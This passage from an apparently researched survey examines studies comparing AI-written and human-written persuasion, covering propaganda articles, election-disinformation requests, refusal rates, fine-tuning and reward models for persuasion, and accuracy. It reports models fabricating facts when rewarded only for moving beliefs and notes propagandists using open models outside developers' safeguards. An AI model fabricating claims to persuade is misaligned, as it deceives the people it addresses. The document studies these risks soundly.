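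Vaccinated readers rated GPT-3's arguments slightly higher than the CDC's, at 4.17 and 4.07 out of 5. Unvaccinated readers rated them 3.05 and 2.76. Unvaccinated readers' attitudes to vaccination averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message, on a nine-point scale.

But the researchers did not screen the CDC's messages in the same way, because they assumed that these were of consistent professional quality. Several might well have failed. One explained that fever after a vaccination is normal, and another gave advice on listening to friends who have doubts. GPT-3's drafts tended to fail the persuasion criterion when they gave health information without asking the reader to do anything, and some of the CDC's messages did the same. So the experiment shows that a careful editor could get ten messages from GPT-3 that people rated above ordinary CDC posts, but not that GPT-3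 was the better writer.

In a further experiment, 1,496 people read slightly adapted versions of the same messages, with a label naming the CDC, a doctor or AI as the source, or with no label.

| Label shown | Argument strength, GPT-3 messages | Argument strength, CDC messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 3.60 |
| AI | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| CDC | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Doctor | 3.79 | 3.70 |

When the messages had no label, people again preferred GPT-3's. On average, people rated messages labelled as AI lower than messages labelled as the CDC's or not labelled at all, and they said they trusted AI less than the CDC or doctors. Karinshak and colleagues conclude that people preferred GPT-3's messages except when they were labelled as AI. But their averages show no preference under the CDC label either, and a health agency would normally publish under its own name.

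### GPT-3's propaganda articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, screened far less and measured agreement instead of ratings. They started with six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. They kept three generated articles per topic and discarded drafts only if they were much shorter or longer than the human-written ones.

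In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first said how much they agreed with the main claims on four topics without reading anything about them, which provided the control figures. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and said how much they agreed with the main claims on those. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.

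The AI articles' share of the original propaganda's effect is:

share = (AI agreement − control agreement) ÷ (original agreement − control agreement)

For the articles that passed only the length check, this is (43.5 − 24.4) ÷ (47.4 − 24.4) = 19.1 ÷ 23.0, or 83%.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Effect | Share of original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | | |
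| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 pp | 100% |
| GPT-3, length check only | 43.5% | 19.1 pp | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-thesis articles removed | 45.6% | 21.2 pp | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 pp | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 pp | 123% |

Two of the 18 articles never argued for the intended claim, and removing them raised average agreement by 2.1 points. Because each topic counted equally, those two must have drawn about 19 points less agreement than the other GPT-3 articles on their topics, which means they had almost no effect.

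Removing these two articles closed 2.1 points of the 3.9-point gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda, or a little over half. The remaining 1.8 points were not statistically significant, but some other GPT-3 articles also did clearly worse than the originals, including one about Saudi Arabia paying for a border wall. Goldstein and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the gap to these two articles in a later policy brief with the same title.

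Removing the off-thesis articles was fair to both sides, because the researchers had taken the claims from the six original articles, which would all have passed the same check. But picking the best of three AI-written articles was unfair to the originals, because there was only one per topic. The researchers also seem to have picked the winners using the same answers from which they calculated the 52.7%, so an article could win partly through luck in who read it. If about 300 people read each article, picking the best of three equally good ones would still appear to add more than 2 points. The real gain from picking was therefore probably smaller than the 6.3 points in the table. Testing the winners on new readers would have given a fairer estimate.

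Some of the originals contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. They are still a sensible baseline for judging what AI could add to a propaganda campaign, because real propagandists had published them.

### What newer models have changed

GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the pass rates in these two studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) used four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models paraphrased or rewrote human-written persuasive texts, or wrote new ones from one-sentence summaries. Two trained annotators then checked 400 of the English outputs. A text passed only if both agreed that it kept to the facts the model was given, was persuasive and followed the instructions.

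The pass rate was 88.2%, or 97.7% on the two persuasion criteria alone, without the check on facts. At 88%, getting 20 usable texts should take about 23 drafts, compared with about 150 at GPT-3's 13%.

The comparison is inexact because Modzelewski and colleagues' models had a source to work from, while GPT-3 had to write about a disease that did not exist when its training data ended. Still, models no longer seem to have much trouble staying on topic or trying to persuade. Most of the failures were minor departures from the source's facts, which a reviewer can easily miss in fluent text, so checking accuracy still needs the most human time.

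### Refusals

Newer models brought a different problem because developers train them to decline some requests. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. They sent each model 50 harmless questions about elections and 2,200 requests for material that a fictional British disinformation campaign might use.

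An automated judge sorted the replies into four groups: compliance, open refusal, soft refusal (such as a neutral text where the request was for a one-sided one), and incoherent text. The researchers needed all four because the oldest models rarely refused but often wrote nonsense, and counting only refusals would have made those models look cooperative and capable.

The judge identified 98% of the open refusals among 100 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, but 16% of the replies it classified as refusals were something else. A study that relied on such a judge would discard some usable texts.

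Only three of the 13 models openly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Overall, the models refused 12.4% of requests for false stories about members of parliament and 6.8% of requests for false information about voting. The models that refused most were more likely to refuse requests for a right-wing voice than for a left-wing one.

Because of that imbalance, if researchers screen political texts by deleting only the refusals, the remaining AI texts may lean left while the human texts do not. They can avoid this by also dropping the human texts on the same topic and side, or by reporting each side separately. Even then, the results apply only to texts that the model did not refuse to write.

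In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in the UK judged whether texts came from a person or an AI. Each participant saw texts from one model mixed with texts by human researchers. For nine of the 13 models, people mistook the AI texts for human writing more than half the time on average. They made this mistake most often with Llama 3 (62%), followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%).

The researchers left refusals in this test, and readers could easily recognise them as AI, which lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Gemma. According to Williams and colleagues, both would have been among the most human-seeming models without the refusals. As in the automated persuasion tests that scored refusals as zero, these scores reflect both how well a model can write and how often it refuses.

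### Screening human texts

Researchers select human texts too, sometimes more strictly than AI ones. In 2019, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced a contest for a philosophical argument that would get people to give to charity. Schwitzgebel and other colleagues had tried several times to write one, but none of their arguments had raised donations.

They received 90 arguments, according to the paper that followed, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. Schwitzgebel says they first chose 20 that seemed well written and convincing, kept to dry philosophical argument and together covered a range of approaches. About 2,500 people then each read one of the 20 and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. They retested the five arguments with the highest average donations on about 335 new readers each. Average donations for these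 five ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, compared with $2.58 among people who read part of a school physics textbook.

Testing the finalists again on new people was good practice, because luck in the first round could not inflate the second-round averages. But the result is about five arguments that had survived two rounds of selection, so comparing them with a chatbot's first draft would favour the humans. An experiment on conversations that recruits its human persuaders through a tournament gives the humans a similar advantage.

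The team later tested all 90 arguments on about 9,000 people. Schwitzgebel's blog post *what types of argument convince people* (2024) reports that the best one, which had not won the contest, brought in an average of $4.88, compared with about $3.40 for the rest. With about 100 readers per argument and a standard deviation of $3, each average has a standard error of about 30 cents. The highest average among 90 equally good arguments would therefore be about 75 cents above the mean by chance. This one was almost $1.50 above it, so the argument was probably better than most, though by less than the measured difference.

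### Picking the best draft

Even when every draft is usable, some will persuade more people than others, and someone who picks well can gain a lot. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain is:

gain = r × k × standard deviation of the drafts' effects

Here r is the correlation between the picker's scores and the drafts' true effects, and k is how many standard deviations the best draft in a group lies above the average. The value of k is 0.85 for three drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A perfect picker, with r = 1, gains about 1.5 standard deviations by choosing the best of ten.

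Real pickers are much less accurate. In the first round of the donation contest, the averages varied 1.58 times as much as chance alone would produce, which implies that about 37% of the variation was real and that r was roughly 0.6, even with 120 readers per argument. Readers' ratings are probably less accurate still. They were right in 58% of the 151 comparisons described earlier, which corresponds to an r of about 0.25. The true r may be somewhat higher, because the attitude measurements were noisy too.

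| Drafts to choose from | Perfect picker (r = 1) | Trial with 120 readers per text (r = 0.6) | Readers' ratings (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.63 |

The gains in the table are in standard deviations. If the drafts' effects on a 0 to 100 attitude scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing one of ten drafts adds 3.1 points when the choice is always the most persuasive draft and 0.8 points when it is based on ratings. Even 0.8 points is four times the difference between the AI and human messages in Bai and colleagues' smoking-ban experiment. An automated judge can also choose the draft, and developers can train a model specifically to predict which drafts will persuade.

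This effect will remain as models improve. As pass rates approach 100%, rejecting bad drafts changes the average less, but picking the best draft still raises it as long as the usable drafts differ in quality.

### Screening only one side

Suppose that AI and human writers are equally persuasive. In each group, 60% of drafts raise support for a policy by 5 points, and the other 40% are off topic and have no effect, so both groups average 3 points. If the researchers remove only the AI's off-topic drafts, the AI average rises to 5 points and the AI appears to lead by 2. If they remove the off-topic drafts from both groups, both average 5 points.

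Researchers have to apply the same checks to the AI-written and human-written texts, or check neither. Checking only one side can give it a false lead, which a larger sample of readers would only measure more precisely. Researchers can compare typical drafts by checking neither side, or usable drafts by checking both. If they check both, they should also report each side's pass rate, because one side may have needed many more attempts.

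Comparing the best of ten AI drafts with a single human draft can be reasonable, because a campaign might face that choice. Ten drafts from a model cost almost nothing, while ten from a professional writer cost about ten times as much as one. But the AI side then includes the person or program that chose the draft, so the study should report how many drafts there were and how long the selection took.

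Caffier and colleagues report no selection of the best AI or human posts. In their first experiment, readers gave an average of 14.2% of a 10-cent bonus to the charity in each AI post, compared with 12.7% for each human post. In the second, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, the averages were 13.3% and 10.5%. The differences were small, but selecting the best posts from only one group is unlikely to explain them.

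## How much tuning a model needs to write acceptable persuasive text

Besides choosing among drafts, users and developers can change what a model writes, with anything from a one-line request to further training on thousands of conversations. GPT-3 needed a lot of this tuning to write acceptable persuasive text, but current models need very little. For them, the more intensive methods mostly add a few extra points of attitude change, sometimes with more false claims.

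### Requests, prompts and examples

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. After only its general training, a model may answer a request for a vaccination appeal with a list of similar requests, because a document that begins with one such request might well continue with more. Developers therefore train their models further to follow instructions, a step called post-training, so a plain request now usually produces a usable text.

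A detailed prompt also describes the audience, the facts to use or the style of argument. The best evidence on what this adds comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

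The researchers picked one of eight prompts at random for each conversation. The best prompt, an instruction to use lots of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points. The plainest, a one-line instruction to be as persuasive as possible, moved them by 8.3 points, almost four-fifths as much.

| What the prompt asked for | Effect compared with the plain request |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.3 pp |
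| Whichever of the other strategies seemed useful | +1.4 pp |
| Techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 pp |
| Signs that other people agree | 0.0 pp |
| Stories and personal experience | 0.0 pp |
| Appeals to the listener's own moral values | −0.8 pp |
| Asking for the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 pp |

The last two strategies come from research on how people persuade each other. Both did worse than giving the model no strategy, and they produced the fewest checkable claims. Across the prompts, the number of claims correlated with the size of the effect at 0.77, and each extra claim went with a 0.3-point larger effect. With only eight prompts, though, the plausible range for that correlation is 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that listening and storytelling may work better when a person does them, for example because people expect less empathy from an AI.

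Hackenburg and colleagues later tested leading models against expert persuaders, giving the models the same kind of information prompt and no special training. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than champion debaters did, apparently because they could supply more information in the time available.

The next step up is to paste a few good texts into the prompt as examples. The model picks up their length, tone and structure, including features that the user might struggle to describe. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Two sample messages more than doubled GPT-3's pass rate on vaccination appeals. Models that follow instructions well need examples less to stay on topic, but examples can still greatly change how they write.

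### Fine-tuning a model on one philosopher

Fine-tuning trains a model on chosen texts by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text.

For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 in March 2022 on most of Daniel Dennett's philosophical work, with his cooperation. The training material was 15 books and 269 articles, about two million words, and the training went through it four times.

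The researchers then put ten questions to Dennett on subjects such as free will, consciousness and God, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They gave the model the same questions, laid out as an interview, with no other instructions. They collected four of its answers to each question and did not select for quality. They dropped answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. For eight questions they discarded two answers at most, but the other two questions took 16 and 22 attempts.

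Readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from among four written by the model, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like Dennett or, for ordinary participants, like a real philosopher.

| Readers | Number | Picked the real answer | Rating, Dennett's answers | Rating, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
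| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had expected the experts to score 80%. They scored 51%, and even that was partly because of a superficial clue. The experts did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model nearly always used their surnames. On the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, only 5 of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, and 11 chose the same model-written answer.

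Still, 51% is a better score than it sounds, because picking one answer from five is harder than picking one from two. If readers' impressions of the answers follow a bell curve, 51% with five answers corresponds to about 77% with one real and one artificial answer, so the experts could usually, but not reliably, tell the two apart.

The test measures whether the model can pass for Dennett, which is only loosely related to whether its philosophy is any good. A dull answer can still sound like him. Nobody scored the answers for soundness or originality, and a single paragraph is too short for a sustained argument. One answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave it 1.20, tied for the lowest score, while non-experts gave it 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's real answers. The non-experts seem to have been judging whether the text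 sounded philosophical.

A plagiarism checker found no passages that matched the training texts, and the matching strings of six or more words were mostly stock phrases, so the model wasn't simply copying. But the researchers did not run the same test on GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from fine-tuning and how much it could have achieved with a good prompt.

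### Fine-tuning and rewards for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could make a model more persuasive. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify, one with 8 billion weights and the other with 405 billion. They fine-tuned both on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The average gain in persuasiveness was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

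In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model already trained on conspiracy material produced an average attitude change of 0.103, and one further fine-tuned on persuasive texts produced 0.178 (d = 0.30). That is a 73% gain, but from a weak starting point. The data supported none of the study's other hypotheses. Perhaps fine-tuning on good examples helps most when the model starts as a poor persuader.

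The method that worked for Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. At each turn of a new conversation, the writing model drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method does not change the writing model.

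The table gives the effect on opinions, in points, with and without each method. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. The researchers couldn't fine-tune the companies' own models in the same way.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned | Reward model picks replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
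| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | | 8.9 | |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | | 9.7 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | | 11.8 | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | | 12.7 | |

The study's best-known figure, that post-training made AI up to 51% more persuasive, comes from the first row. The effect there rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which is a 51% increase. For a group that starts with an average agreement of 50, this is the difference between ending at about 56 and about 59, not an extra 51% of people won over. The same method added 28% to the larger Llama and 8% to the newer GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the companies' models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

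When its replies were picked this way, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, present this as proof that very small, freely available models can match huge proprietary ones, but I would make a narrower claim.

 

The tuned Llama was still well behind GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The small model also relied on a large proprietary one, because the reward model that picked each of its replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Someone could presumably build a reward model from an open model instead, but the experiments did not include one.

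Developers can also train the writing model itself, using a reward that scores its text and makes high-scoring text more likely. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that when the reward depended only on how far beliefs moved, bad behaviour such as fabrication increased substantially. Under such a reward, an honest argument and a dishonest one get the same score if they move beliefs equally. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also counted good behaviour made the models, even small ones, both better behaved and more persuasive.

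### Model size and personalisation

Model size matters most among the smallest models. In the first *Science* experiment, a model with half a billion weights moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the largest Llama moved them by 8.7. Across all the models without persuasion training, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with another 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable trend with compute among the models that companies had post-trained using their own methods.

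"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" argues that post-training now matters more than size. Its main evidence is that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the paper assumes is the same size. By comparison, the paper's trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing. But the 3.5 figure includes conversations in which the reward model picked the replies. Without those, the gap was 3.15 points, about the same as the predicted gain. The comparison also rests on an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the size of either version. Even if post-training only matched a hundredfold increase in computing, that would support the broader point, because such an increase is enormously expensive.

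Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, about a fifth of what the information prompt added. The researchers tried putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender, education and party, and giving such details to the reward model. No method added as much as 1 point. A gain of this size could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but it is much smaller than people commonly fear from messages that exploit each person's weak spots.

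### The cost in accuracy

A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy was often lower where persuasion was strongest. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Using the reward model with Llama lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

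Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. With this combination, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

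The false claims do not seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models make false claims because they run out of reliable facts when pressed to supply more and more. If so, a campaign could check the claims and cut the false ones without losing much of the effect, though these experiments did not test that.

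### Rewarding good moral arguments

A reward for changing minds doesn't measure whether the argument is sound. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) instead rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments, hoping that a model that argues better would also judge better.

Researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments at a time about each dilemma from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a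 tie.

The model was a reasonable judge before training. On pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time when it reached a consistent verdict, but it failed to reach one on a third of the pairs. The researchers then tested the trained model on new moral questions. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test result | Original model | After reward training | Four worked examples |
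|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

After training, the model was more decisive and consistent, but its moral judgement did not improve. When two people in a conflict each told their side, it still agreed with both of them nearly as often as before. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables. It also used "must" and "should" more often and gave reasons with "because" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept whatever premise the user supplies, because that is the easiest way to reach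 one.

Putting four examples in the prompt improved the model's consistency more than training did, and it also reduced the model's tendency to side with the storyteller. But even this simple method had large side effects. The model became far more likely to accept the user's framing, and it labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5. The study used only one small model, so larger models might behave differently. It also trained the model only once in each set-up, and no human rated the trained model's arguments.

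### What misuse now takes

Even with good examples in the prompt, people using GPT-3 had to discard most of the vaccination messages it wrote. Imitating a particular author, Dennett, required a technical specialist to fine-tune the model on his collected works. Propagandists today can type one sentence into an ordinary chatbot and, if it doesn't refuse, expect a fluent text that argues the side they asked for. Asking for facts and evidence, the most effective known addition to the prompt, takes no special skill.

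Training for persuasion is still expensive. The reward model used 56,283 conversations, which at nine minutes each took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At £12 an hour, the basic rate that Hackenburg and colleagues later paid ordinary online workers to act as persuaders, that time would cost about £100,000, not counting computing. With this training, a small open model gained three points but was still less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o without persuasion training. The researchers have not made the raw conversations public, for privacy reasons, so others can't reuse them.

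Paying to tune a model makes most sense for someone who cannot use the leading models, either because they refuse the request or because the company that runs them might notice. An open model runs on the user's own computer, outside the developer's safeguards, and a tuned copy costs almost nothing to share. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale.

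Honest users have to do most of the fact-checking, because a propagandist can leave inaccurate claims in. A health agency, for example, has to catch the seven inaccurate claims in a long, persuasive conversation.

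## Single messages: AI-written against human-written

A single message is one that readers cannot answer, such as a leaflet, a fundraising post or an opinion column. When readers don't know who wrote the message, AI text has usually changed their minds about as much as human text, and slightly more in some recent tests. The result depends heavily on who the human writers are.

### The standard design

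In the standard design, people and a model write messages supporting the same claim from roughly the same instructions, and readers are randomly assigned texts without being told the source. The texts should also be about equally long, since a longer message has room for more arguments. In the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-3's messages averaged 189 words and the human ones 158, although both were written from the same prompt. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* by collecting the human messages first and then asking GPT-4 for about 187 words, the human average.

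The number of texts on each side matters as well, because the uncertainty in the gap between the two sides has two parts:

standard error² = 2 × (text SD² ÷ texts per side + reader SD² ÷ readers per side)

Text SD is the standard deviation of the texts' true effects, and reader SD is the standard deviation of readers' answers. Adding readers reduces only the uncertainty that comes from reader SD. If the text SD is 2 points, a test with three texts per side leaves the gap between AI and human texts uncertain by about 3.2 points either way, even with a million readers. With fifty texts per side, as in the smoking-ban experiment, the uncertainty from text SD falls to 0.8 points.

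### Against members of the public

The smoking-ban experiment was the first of three by Bai and colleagues, with 4,829 people in all. In the second, on an assault weapons ban, the human messages raised support by 2.4 points and the AI messages by 1.8. Combining the two results puts the AI messages about 0.3 points behind, with a plausible range from 1.3 points behind to 0.7 ahead, so any difference is probably small. The third experiment had no human texts. It tested AI messages on four more policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and they raised support by an average of 3.2 points.

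In the first two experiments, another group read AI messages that a person had picked as the most persuasive of five. These did 0.9 points better than unpicked AI messages, with a plausible range from no gain to 1.9 points. The earlier formula for picking drafts predicts a gain of about 0.6 points if the picker is as accurate as readers' ratings, which is reasonably close to the observed gain.

In an exploratory analysis, the AI messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. Their effect was about 2.5 points larger on someone whose support started at 80 out of 100 than on someone who started at 30, while the human messages showed no such pattern. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Robb Willer, one of the researchers, suggests that foreign or domestic groups could use such messages to deepen political divisions.

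In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a test of five of its own models on a wider range of subjects. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side, making 56 claims. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Each model wrote four arguments per claim, one for each of four prompts:

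- make a compelling case to someone undecided or opposed
- write as an expert in persuasion, using rhetorical techniques
- use logical reasoning
- make the argument as convincing as possible, inventing facts and sources if useful

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again. Most didn't change their rating or moved up by one point. The human arguments had the largest average effect, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Within each size class, newer models were more persuasive than older ones.

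This tie is less precise than the one Bai and colleagues found, because only three people read each argument, giving about 1,200 ratings for Opus and the human writers together. If the changes in readers' opinions had a standard deviation of 1 point, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be about 0.16 points, or 2.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

Anthropic also averaged each model's score over the four prompts. Someone using the model would choose the prompt that works best, so the average probably understates what Opus could do. However, the best prompt overall was the one that let the model invent facts, which the human writers were not explicitly allowed to do.

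### Against political consultants

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with eight consultants recruited from US political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages, three on each side of three issues. GPT-4 wrote messages from nearly the same prompt, either without a role or in the role of a partisan Democrat or Republican. The study ran in late 2023 with 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person read one message on each issue and then gave their opinion, except for a control group that saw no messages.

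The table shows how many points more (or fewer) GPT-4's messages moved opinion than the consultants' did.

| Claim the message supported | Political side | GPT-4, no role | GPT-4 playing the reader's own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | Right | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | Right | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | Right | +6.3 | +5.9 |
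| US elections are not rigged | Left | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are a bad solution to illegal immigration | Left | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | Left | +1.5 | +1.2 |

Without an assigned role, GPT-4 led the consultants by an average of 4.6 points on the right-leaning claims and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones, where none of the differences was statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The obvious explanation for the gap is that the consultants argued badly for positions they opposed. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which the researchers take as a sign of equal effort. But a 190-word message can still lack the arguments a supporter would use.

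GPT-4 roughly tied with the consultants on the left-leaning messages, which are the fairer test because consultants normally work for their own side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes from several studies that AI can match human experts at writing fixed persuasive text. However, the consultants wrote these messages alone for a study, while they tend to work in teams and may spend weeks on a message. The 190-word format may also have been unfamiliar to them.

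Having GPT-4 write as a partisan added little persuasive effect. The researchers had expected readers to respond better to a writer who seemed to share their party's language and beliefs. Compared with messages GPT-4 wrote without a role, messages written in a role that matched the reader's party were 1.2 points more persuasive when they argued for the three statements and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against them. Neither difference was significant. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so many may not have noticed the role. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to name its party or use other open signs of membership, though a real propagandist might well do so.

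### Appeals for money

The two donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues had 658 and 642 American readers. Each reader saw six charity posts on one page, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and divided their 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. They also rated how persuasive each post was and could mark it with "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike".

| | First experiment, AI | First experiment, trained writers | Second experiment, AI | Second experiment, public |
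|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus given to each post's charity | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

GPT-4.5's text outperformed the human-written text on every measure, but only slightly. In the first experiment, its lead was 0.11 standard deviations for donations and about twice that for ratings. A researcher who had only the ratings would have expected a larger effect on donations.

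The second experiment reused the AI posts from the first, so both groups of human writers can be compared with the same posts. Posts by writers trained in behavioural science brought in 89% as much as the AI posts, and posts by members of the public brought in 79%. The public did worse even though they competed for a prize and wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser.

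Because the bonus was fixed, each cent given to one charity left a cent less for the others or for the participant. The experiments therefore show that AI posts won a larger share when they appeared next to human ones. No group saw only one kind of post, so the experiments don't show that a charity would raise more in total by switching to AI. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between readers and between charities but not between writers, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

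Some posts addressed a particular group, such as older, religious, right-leaning men. Personalisation had no clear benefit over a general appeal in the first experiment. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%. Showing people a post meant for a different group reduced the effect of the AI posts more than that of the human ones. In the second experiment, AI posts' persuasiveness rating fell from 4.94 for a general appeal to 4.55 for a mismatched one, while the rating for human posts barely changed. A charity with unreliable data about its donors would do better to send everyone the same appeal.

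### Averaging the studies

Hölbling and colleagues at LMU Munich did a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of studies that directly compared AI and human persuaders. They screened 112 records and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The seven include the experiments by Bai, Goldstein and Karinshak and their colleagues, but not those with Anthropic's models or the political consultants.

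The average difference was g = 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09, so a large average advantage for either side is unlikely. On a 0 to 100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, the AI's average lead would be half a point, with a range from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

The individual results varied a lot around this average. A common measure of such variation is I²:

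I² = 1 − (variation expected by chance ÷ variation observed)

Here I², a measure of heterogeneity, was 76%, so the results varied about four times as much as they would have if every study had measured the same true difference. The AI's advantage seems to change with the setting, and an average near zero can occur when AI does better in some studies and humans do better in others.

As a rough estimate from the published figures, the true difference in a new study of the same general kind could plausibly lie anywhere between g = −0.2 and g = 0.25. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that range runs from a human lead of 5 points to an AI lead of 6, so the average alone is little help in planning a particular campaign.

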